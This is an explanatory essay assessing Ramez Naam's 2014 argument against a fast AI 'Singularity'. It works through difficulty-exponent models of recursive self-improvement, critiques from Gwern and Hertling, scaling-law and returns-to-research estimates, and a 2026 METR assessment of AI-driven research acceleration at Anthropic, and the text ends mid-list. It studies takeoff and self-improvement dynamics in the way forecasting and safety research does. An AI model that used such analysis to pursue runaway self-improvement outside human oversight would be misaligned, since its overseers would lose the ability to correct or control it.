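# Ramez Naam's "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" (2014) and how its arguments have held up

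## What the 2014 post claimed

"The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" is a February 2014 essay about the future of artificial intelligence by Ramez Naam, an American technologist and science fiction writer. It appeared as a guest post on the blog of the British novelist Charlie Stross. Futurists use "Singularity", a term borrowed from mathematics and physics, to mean a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. Naam argued that no such point was near. He thought that a self-improving AI would not rapidly outpace its makers, that few people had any reason to build a machine with a will of its own, and that uploading a brain (scanning it and simulating its thinking) was possible but a long way off.

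Naam had spent thirteen years at Microsoft, where he led teams working on Outlook, Internet Explorer and Bing, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Ramez Naam*. By 2014 he had published *Nexus* and *Crux*, two novels about a technology that links human minds directly, and was teaching at Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to found. Naam wrote that people therefore assumed he believed in a Singularity within his lifetime, and he wrote the post partly to correct them.

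A sequel on the same blog, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", supported the first argument with some mathematics. By 15 February, a blogger was recommending both posts in *Are we headed for a Singularity?*. On 12 May 2015, Naam put an updated copy of the first post on his website as *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He had opened the original by asking whether a Singularity was imminent, but opened the update by asking whether AI was a threat. His two-line answer was not soon, because a lack of incentives meant that "very little strong AI work is happening", and probably no sudden takeoff even if someone succeeded. He also changed the arithmetic of his argument about rising difficulty and added a chart from the sequel.

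### Two meanings of one word

Naam first encountered the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) built on a passage that the British statistician I. J. Good had written in the 1960s. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that one could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

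Vinge added a claim about speed, which Good's passage leaves open. He saw no reason why progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and Naam put those words in bold because so much of the argument depends on them. The comparison with a mathematical singularity comes from these shrinking intervals. Suppose the first successor takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of generations fits inside two years. If every generation takes a full year instead, machines may still improve exponentially, but there is no date at which growth becomes infinite.

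Naam equated Vinge's scenario with a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion that takes anywhere from minutes to weeks, rather than the years or decades of a soft takeoff. He called it "almost certainly wrong", a phrase already in the 2014 original, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence.

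Vinge had raised similar doubts himself when he discussed how the Singularity might fail to happen. He noted a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Vinge treated these problems as a possibility to watch for, while Naam made the complexity of design and of neurons central to his case.

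The other meaning of "Singularity" is weaker. Naam thought that over the previous decade popular usage had shifted from a runaway process to "the creation of digital minds, period", and he attributed much of this shift to Kurzweil's books and talks. He would not have used the word this way, since digital minds could arrive without a runaway process. But he called their creation a big deal and had no doubt that it was possible, because matter in brains already thinks, so other matter could too. He expected it to be "harder than many project", whether people tried to write a mind in software or upload one.

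Naam describes a digital mind as sentient (meaning that it has experiences), self-aware, self-motivated, and able to reason at least as well as a person. These properties won't necessarily appear together, and much of the later disagreement about whether he was right arises because readers have different ones in mind.

Naam also made the softer Singularity, as he called it, sound closer to Kurzweil's idea than it is. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the word only for a time when machine intelligence greatly exceeds all human brainpower combined, and he treated human-level machine intelligence as an earlier milestone. The softer Singularity is closer to that milestone.

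### The forecasts he was arguing against

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. To avoid the suspicion that such forecasts always stay thirty years away, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Kurzweil's dates were 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Naam claimed that neither version of the Singularity was "on the immediate horizon", without addressing these dates one by one.

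Naam's argument about incentives resembles one the novelist Bruce Sterling made a year earlier. In a short piece for Edge (2013), Sterling declared that the Singularity was "just not happening". Google had recently hired Kurzweil, and Sterling commented that a firmly commercial company would not finance the end of the human era.

A survey that Müller and Bostrom ran between November 2012 and May 2013 is better evidence of what researchers expected. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the results. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The answers below are medians.

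| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
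| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The pooled figure of 2040 depends heavily on one group, since 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and were committed to building it. The most-cited authors said 2050, but only 29 of them answered. Answers to the 50% question also varied widely, with a mean year of 2081 and seven people choosing "never".

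Naam's view of a hard takeoff was close to that of the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The typical respondent saw only a one-in-ten chance that vastly superhuman machines would follow within two years of human-level ones. It is harder to compare their views on when digital minds will arrive, because Naam named no year and the survey asked about the ability to do jobs, which a machine could have without being conscious.

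They also asked which lines of research would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents. Artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, got 40%, slightly less than "integrated cognitive architectures". In the general-intelligence group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, another name for uploading, but none of the most-cited authors did.

### AI in February 2014

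The AI that most people used in early 2014 was Google Search, which Naam called almost certainly the most successful and profitable AI in the world. It was a collection of narrow programs, some to rank pages and others to catch spam or match advertisements. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Naam was unimpressed. He credited it with a fast buzzer finger, a fair ability to parse clues and a large store of obscure facts. He found Google's experimental self-driving cars "utterly amazing", but no closer to sentience than Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997. His survey omits the development that mattered most for what followed. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They had trained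 it on two graphics chips made for video games. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. In December 2013 the London company DeepMind described a network that learned several Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and Google bought the company the next month. These were still specialized systems. No program of the time could hold an open-ended conversation or write working software from a description in plain English. Naam singled out his friend Ben Goertzel's approach to general AI as promising, but said nobody could judge it until it worked.

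### Which claims can be checked

Naam wrote a blog essay and did not present his claims as forecasts. The claims below, worded as in the updated copy, are the ones that events could support or contradict.

| Claim | Date Naam attached | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A hard takeoff is "almost certainly wrong" | None | AIs that build better successors in less and less time, over weeks or less |
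| The first smarter-than-human AI will not equal all the people and computers that produced it | None | A first such AI that does |
| Neither kind of Singularity will come for "quite a long time" | None | Either kind arriving soon |
| Very little work on strong AI is under way, for lack of incentive | The present (2015) | Large budgets and teams devoted to it at the time |
| AI assistants will carry out complex instructions without being sentient | None | Evidence that such work requires sentience |
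| Ethical problems will slow research on sentient AI "tremendously" | None | Such research going ahead at full speed despite them |
| A supercomputer able to simulate a whole human brain in real time will be on the market | "roughly 2035 – 2040" | No such machine by 2040 |
| No scanner will image a living human brain down to single synapses without harming it | "the next century" | A scanner that does |
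| Early uploads will quite likely behave not quite right | None | A first upload that is faithful |

Only two rows give dates for future events, and neither date has passed. Naam took both from his 2013 essay at the back of *Crux*. The novelist William Hertling (2014) quoted the 2035–2040 estimate in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, a reply published the same month as the original post, so the estimate was in that post as well. It concerns only computing power. A computer that powerful could go on sale on schedule before anyone had a wiring diagram of a brain to run on it, so a correct estimate would be little evidence about uploading. The scanner claim could be proved wrong at any time, but nobody can confirm it before the next century.

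The undated claims have a different problem. "Quite a long time" could mean almost anything, and two readers in 2014 interpreted it differently. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* took Naam's main point to be that the Singularity was not twenty years away. Hertling allowed that Naam might be right and that it could be a hundred years off instead of twenty or thirty. A Singularity in 2040 would fit the first reading but not the second. A fair test is whether the world has moved toward or away from the dates Naam disputed, particularly Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029.

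Sentience is even harder to assess, because there is no agreed test for it. Naam expected strong demand for "the semblance of sentience", for instance in an AI secretary that deals with other people on its owner's behalf, and he thought engineers could supply it as "all artifice". A machine that talks convincingly about its feelings is therefore no evidence against him. Researchers can test whether a system reasons as well as a person, or pursues goals over a long stretch of work, so those parts of his description of a digital mind can be judged separately.

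Naam's reasons are easier to check than his conclusions. He argued that each step up in intelligence takes disproportionately more effort than the last, and economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure how much more. He also argued that companies had nothing to gain from building a mind with its own volition, a claim we can compare with what companies have since funded and sold. A conclusion can still be right when a reason for it is wrong. If difficulty rises more slowly than Naam supposed, limits on chips, electricity or the time experiments take could still prevent a hard takeoff.

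## The argument that rising difficulty prevents a runaway

Naam's reason for dismissing a hard takeoff was a claim about problems in general, which he then applied to the problem of designing a mind. His argument has four steps:

1. Most interesting real-world problems get harder faster than they get bigger.
2. Designing intelligence is probably one of them, so a mind of intelligence 2 takes more than twice the effort of a mind of intelligence 1.
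3. An AI that designs its successor will therefore make a smaller proportional gain than its own designers did, and the successor will make a smaller one still.
4. Gains that keep shrinking never become a runaway.

His evidence for the first step came from computational chemistry, the use of computers to calculate how molecules behave. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet Naam pointed out that the work is still hard. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. The fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to the square of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms quadruples the time.

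Naam called both quadratic and exponential problems non-linear, but the exponential ones are a far worse obstacle. With a trillion times more computing power, a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of atoms can handle a million times as many atoms. If the time doubled with every extra particle, the same increase would allow only about forty more particles.

Naam had no direct evidence that designing a mind is like either. He offered the N² figure conditionally and "by analogy". In the sequel, which Gwern quotes, he called exponential difficulty "not at all unlikely", because it turns up in quantum simulation, some protein folding and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) had proposed that each side in this debate write down its curve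 of returns on reinvested intelligence, so that historical evidence could count against it. Naam offered a curve but did little to test it.

### Two versions of the arithmetic

In the 2014 original, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. If designing intelligence is an N² problem, he wrote, this AI could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself", which is "not escape velocity". In the updated copy, the new AI is 40% more intelligent than its designer. The next gain is 19%, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence has doubled overall.

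Naam got the 70% figure by mistakenly dividing by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying. On the original figures, an AI twice as able as the human team would build a machine rated 1.4, even though the team itself had built one rated 2. The mistake came up in the comments under the original post, and Naam replied there.

The updated figures follow from a simple rule. Naam's post contains no formula, so this one is a reconstruction. Give the human team an intelligence of 1, and suppose that building a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I^k, where k is the difficulty exponent. The team spent 2^k units of effort on its AI. An AI of intelligence I can supply I times as much effort in the same period, so it can afford a successor for which I(next)^k = I × 2^k. Taking the k-th root of both sides:

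I(next) = 2 × I^(1/k)

With k = 2, the sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4. The AI's successive gains are 41%, 19% and 9%, which match Naam's as far as he gives them. An AI at level 4 could only build another at level 4, since twice the square root of 4 is 4. For any k above 1, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)), which is 8 for k = 1.5 and 2,048 for k = 1.1. At k = 1 there is no ceiling, and intelligence doubles with every generation.

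Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, graphed this kind of process for several difficulty curves, and Naam published the chart in the sequel. Baumbart defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumed that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Exponential difficulty produced the lowest line on the chart. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. In the updated copy he made an exception for difficulty "very close to" linear, which is a large exception. With k = 1.1, the AIs eventually level off, but the tenth is already more than 100 times as intelligent as the human team.

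Baumbart's definition of intelligence matters because there is no agreed unit for it, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. "Twice as intelligent" therefore means nothing until someone chooses a scale. On Baumbart's scale, an AI of intelligence 2 does twice as much research as the team that built it, and anything that raises research output counts as intelligence, including running faster.

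### Where the ceiling comes from

The rule above makes each AI pay the full cost of its successor from nothing. That suits chemistry, where a simulation of 200 atoms gets little help from an earlier one of 100. But an AI designing its successor would start with its own design and everything its makers had learned. Neither of Naam's posts, as far as Gwern quotes the sequel, deals with this case, but the sums are short. Keep k = 2 and let each AI add its effort to the total so far:

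| Generation | Each design starts from nothing | Each design builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 |

If improvements arrive continuously instead of in generations, the ceiling on intelligence disappears. Total effort E then grows at a rate proportional to intelligence I, and reaching I takes a total effort of I^k, so dI/dt is proportional to I^(2−k). For k = 2 the exponent is zero, and intelligence grows linearly without limit.

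Linear growth is still not a runaway. With k = 2, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much effort as the one before, but the AI doing the work is only twice as able, so the doubling takes twice as long. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on an AI discussion forum, reaches the same dividing line by sorting possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of an AI's software. Doublings come at a steady pace if each tier is about twice as hard as the last, which is the case k = 1. If difficulty rises faster than that, progress is slower than exponential.

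Naam's ceiling depends on an assumption that doesn't fit AI research, but his threshold holds without it. On fixed hardware, any k above 1 makes each doubling take longer than the last, whereas Vinge's intervals keep getting shorter.

Researchers now usually frame this question in terms of the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If reaching intelligence I takes a total effort of I^k, then doubling the effort multiplies intelligence by 2^(1/k), which is 1/k doublings. In this simple model, r = 1/k, so Naam's claim that k is above 1 is equivalent to r being below 1.

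| k | r | Each design starts from nothing | Effort accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | No ceiling; each gain is bigger than the last | Runaway: infinite at a finite date |
| 1 | 1 | Doubles every generation | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | Levels off at 2,048 | Grows as the tenth power of time |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | Levels off at 8 | Grows as the square of time |
| 2 | 0.5 | Levels off at 4 | Grows in a straight line |
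| 3 | 0.33 | Levels off at 2.83 | Grows as the square root of time |

The model treats twice as many researchers as twice as much progress. Ord starts from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Duplication lowers r, so it helps Naam. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent in the growth equation, which is 2 − k here.)

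Economists have since tried to measure r for AI software, but neither side had an estimate in 2014. Without one, much depends on who has the burden of proof. In January 2018 Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued on its blog that the burden falls on those who predict an explosion, because they have to explain why designing machines would produce such a strong feedback loop. Naam could reasonably have said the same of Vinge, although that argument wouldn't have justified the words "almost certainly wrong".

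### Intel as a test case

Naam's one piece of historical evidence was that corporations are already superhuman intelligences working to augment themselves, and none has "achieved transcendence". His favourite example was the chipmaker Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran the software for designing the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's law, the repeated doubling of what a chip can do, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant.

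Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This looks like strong support for Naam, since each step was harder than the last.

But chips improved much faster than the research got harder. A doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings over that period, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only about four. Chips therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. This is a crude calculation, but it puts the returns far above 1. If the chips had been doing all the research themselves, the model above would predict a runaway. But people still did most of it, and Intel could not double its engineers each time it doubled its transistors. Intel's history shows that a feedback loop can avoid a runaway while people do most of the thinking, but Good and Vinge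 were writing about what happens when machines take over that work.

Naam's best reply would be that engineers were not the only constraint. A new chip also depends on advances in photolithography (printing circuits with light) and metallurgy, and on factories that take years to build no matter how clever their designer is.

Naam used the same list of contributors to argue that the first smarter-than-human AI won't come close to matching the combined intelligence of everyone who made it possible, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. He wrote that it might get some good job offers rather than take over the world. His arithmetic assumes a much stronger AI, one that starts out twice as intelligent as its whole team. That assumption is generous to those who expect a runaway, unless the AI can be in many places at once.

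### Copies, hardware and approximations

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, objects that an AI can copy itself at little cost, so its successor need never be less intelligent than itself. This objection is decisive against the 70% figure in the original post. In the updated figures, each AI already improves on the last, so the objection has to rest on the number of copies instead. If ten copies divide the work perfectly, they can do ten times the research of one, which raises the k = 2 ceiling from 4 to 40 even if every design starts from nothing.

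Copies need computers to run on, and Gwern's complaint about the sequel is that Naam held the number of computers fixed. A curve that flattens out on a fixed amount of computing can also be read as showing how much extra computing each further doubling requires, and an AI that can get more has no reason to stop. Naam partly anticipated this objection, noting that Baumbart's chart left out new hardware arriving over time but saying that it did include any hardware the AI designed for itself. That still leaves out buying or renting more existing hardware. Naam could answer that copies duplicate each other's work, and that an AI waiting for new chips can improve only as fast as they are made. Both points are fair, but they support a soft takeoff rather than a ceiling on improvement.

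Gwern also objects that the steep difficulty curves apply to finding exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is the standard example of exponential difficulty, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An AI improving itself only needs a better design than its current one. Naam warned in the post that an approximate answer may be wrong, which he thought an important caveat for an AI trying to bootstrap itself. That is true, but human engineers also work by approximation and fix what breaks, and an AI could do the same if it had time to test its changes. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, has since become a test of how far approximation can go.

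Gwern calls "escape velocity" a straw man. Vinge described the Singularity as a point "where our old models must be discarded", which does not require intelligence to grow without limit. The outcome depends on where the improvement stops. Gwern notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each added neuron presumably brought less than the one before, people ended up in control of the planet. Even Naam's low ceiling of 4 would mean an AI that can do four times the research of the whole organization that built it.

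Part of Gwern's criticism does not apply to Naam. Gwern sets out to refute an argument that concludes AIs will have only small long-term consequences, but Naam never claimed that and called digital minds a big deal. Vinge did predict ever-shorter intervals between successive machines, so evidence that the intervals would lengthen counts against his prediction, whether or not his argument required an infinity.

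### How high and how fast

Naam debated the point with the futurist George Dvorsky in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 exchange on the website io9. They agreed that the word "singularity" had become useless, but for different reasons. Dvorsky said the worry was that intelligence would reach "a value that's pretty damned high in fairly short order", probably as a growing population of expert systems that outdid people in many fields at once. He said nobody expected it to go to infinity. Naam replied that a singularity means dividing by zero, so people who don't mean infinity should stop using the word.

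He then said that for a whole class of problems, exponentially more computing power produces something like linear progress. He compared this with drug development, where progress has slowed exponentially despite better technology, a pattern known as "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). Dvorsky admitted that he was still undecided about a fast takeoff, though he thought massive parallelism might make up for a shortage of processing power.

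Dvorsky's point is stronger than Naam allowed. The philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes the singularity hypothesis, takes it to mean that artificial agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A difficulty exponent alone doesn't determine how intelligent they become or how quickly, because Naam's arithmetic doesn't specify how long a generation takes. Suppose that k = 2, effort accumulates and each generation takes a week. Four weeks after the first AI, its descendant is more than eight times as capable as the team that started the process. The growth is close to linear and each doubling takes longer than the last, but the change over that month would still be alarming. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

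Naam needed an argument about time as well as difficulty, and Hertling supplied one while writing to disagree with him. Hertling imagined a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Testing each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour to check that nothing else has broken. Running the tests one after another would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, and the AI is too big to run many of them at once. Hertling therefore agreed that there would be no hard takeoff.

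A reader discussing Gwern's essay on Hacker News, a technology forum, extended the point to the physical world. Some knowledge comes only from experiments, such as particle physics experiments that need a new accelerator, and "you can't do it faster just because you're a computer". Ord shows more generally that capability cannot reach infinity by a finite date unless the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however much capability rises in each round. He thinks that very unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while as machines replace people and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would become a fast exponential if each round improved the AI by a fixed proportion.

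Hertling disagreed with Naam about what happens next. He accepted that the first general AI would be less intelligent than all its makers combined, but compared it with chess software. He guessed that there are perhaps a few thousand very strong human players, and millions of computers able to run a program that beats them. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 ten years later and a single one ten years after that. Within twenty years there could be a civilization of such AIs, or one running 10,000 times faster. Hertling considered this soft takeoff "very much a singularity".

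None of this requires the AI to design anything, so rising difficulty doesn't rebut it, and Naam had explicitly left general hardware progress out of the chart. The weak point is the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper at that rate for two decades. If it does, testing also becomes less of a bottleneck. After ten years, 10,000 computers of the new generation could run 100 copies of the original AI at once and finish all 12,000 hours of tests in five days. Hertling's delay would then last only if newer AIs were so much bigger, or so much harder to test, that they used up the added computing power as fast as it became available.

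## What AI progress since 2014 shows about self-improvement

Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of a problem that can get exponentially harder, and within seven years a neural network had solved much of the part biologists cared about most. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. Simulating the forces on every atom as the chain folds takes an enormous amount of computing. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a blind prediction contest in 2020, instead predicted the shape using what it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. It also compared each new protein with related ones in other species, because amino acids that mutate together often touch in the folded shape.

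AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Much remains hard, though. When DeepMind ran the program on nearly every human protein in 2021, only 36% of the amino acids had very high confidence predictions. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and others switch between several. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate when a protein had few known relatives, and it did not show how the chain folds into its final shape.

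Exact quantum chemistry is as hard as Naam said, but AlphaFold undercuts his inference that progress will be slow because an exact solution is infeasible. Evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably, so the cases that matter are far easier than the worst ones, and a program can learn the regularities these proteins share.

Naam could also point out that AlphaFold learned from half a century of laboratory work, whereas an AI has no examples of superhuman minds to study. An AI that does research can instead build variants of itself and measure which ones do better, but every test uses computing power.

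### What more computing power buys

Measurements of how AI models improve with computing power support Naam's belief in diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law, a measured relation between a model's error and the resources used to train it. They found that a language model's error in predicting text was proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, as long as the model's size and data grew to match. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the computing power.

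That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because no model can predict text perfectly. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated how much error would remain however large the model became. By their figures, halving the rest takes roughly 90 times as much computing power. Small reductions in error can also matter a lot. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that by the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the quality of the writing had visibly improved as the error fell.

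Progress stayed fast because developers kept multiplying the resources they put in. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in a decade. The cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4 times a year, and the rest of the growth in computing power came from better chips, used for longer and more efficiently. Algorithms also improved, and Epoch estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on language tasks halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

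Together these trends gave developers the equivalent of roughly twelve times as much computing power each year as the year before. Under the 2020 scaling law, that reduces error by 12% a year. The returns diminished as Naam would have expected, but his model of self-improvement assumed that hardware would improve only through the AI's own designs, so it left out most of what kept progress going.

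This growth needs money. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. Naam is less confident that the growth can last. In the outline of a March 2026 talk, *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, he says that the biggest data-centre owners spend 60–90% of their free cash flow on AI, that revenue is only about a tenth of the spending, and that one more doubling may be the limit. If he is right, further acceleration would have to come mainly from software.

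### How steeply difficulty rises

Whether software could accelerate without extra hardware depends on r, the returns to research, which must be below 1 for Naam's argument to hold. Figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of about 5 for Moore's law, as in the Intel example, but about 0.3 for the whole US economy. Epoch's 2024 estimates for software fall between the two. In 2025, Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated r for AI software in general.

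| What is improving | Who made the estimate | r | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Bloom and colleagues | about 5 | 0.2 |
| Image-recognition software | Epoch AI | about 1.4 | 0.7 |
| AI software in general | Forethought | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 0.8 (range 0.3 to 2.5) |
| The chess program Stockfish | Epoch AI | about 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The US economy | Bloom and colleagues | about 0.3 | 3.1 |

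Naam's example of k = 2 lies within Forethought's range, towards the difficult end. That estimate is too uncertain to justify either expecting a runaway or calling one "almost certainly wrong". Forethought's researchers gave a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, better software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

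All these software figures measure efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models built on them describe a "labour explosion", in which the same computers run more and more AI workers of a given ability. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

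AI research needs people or machines to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. The two grew together over the past decade, which also weakens the estimates, because it is hard to tell from past data what would happen if only the thinking sped up. A large workforce of AIs might make up for limited computing power by choosing its experiments better and running fewer of them. Otherwise, the AIs would spend their time waiting for chips, much as Hertling's imaginary AI did with its 12,000 hours of tests.

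In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two economic models to data from four AI companies covering 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power were substitutes in the first model but complements in the second, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. When they are complements, more of one is little use without more of the other. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

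Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to a forecast that AI would soon make research many times faster, makes a more practical case for bottlenecks. It argues that much of the work consists of exploring data and following hunches. For example, the developers of a model called Tülu 3 found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics, a result they found by luck rather than by optimizing a score. The article still predicts rapid progress, but says that "it will not be an obvious acceleration". Interconnects' later *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

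Success at AI research might also not carry over to other work. Code is easy to check, so companies can generate practice problems for it in bulk, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. Judging a business strategy or a novel is much harder. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. Baumbart defined intelligence for Naam's chart as the ability to do AI research, and these objections are weaker against an explosion in that ability than against a sudden leap in every field.

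### The speed-up at Anthropic

Direct evidence came on 5 November 2026 from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR did the assessment at the invitation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

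METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

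The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Companies train towards popular tests, which Interconnects had blamed for making progress look faster than it is. Tests with clear answers also don't show how much better a model has become at open-ended work.

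METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by roughly a fifth without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a jump in its own scores with a model called Claude Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

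Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but said that much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways. The redactions particularly affect the 80% figure because they include METR's reasons for crediting AI. The public evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the public evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

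Anthropic's own account changed over these months. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

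Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes such progress or expects it. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, it said it had done so. It based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

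### From twofold to takeoff

To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If the growth of computing power stays the same, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
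2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers must work about four to nine times as fast.
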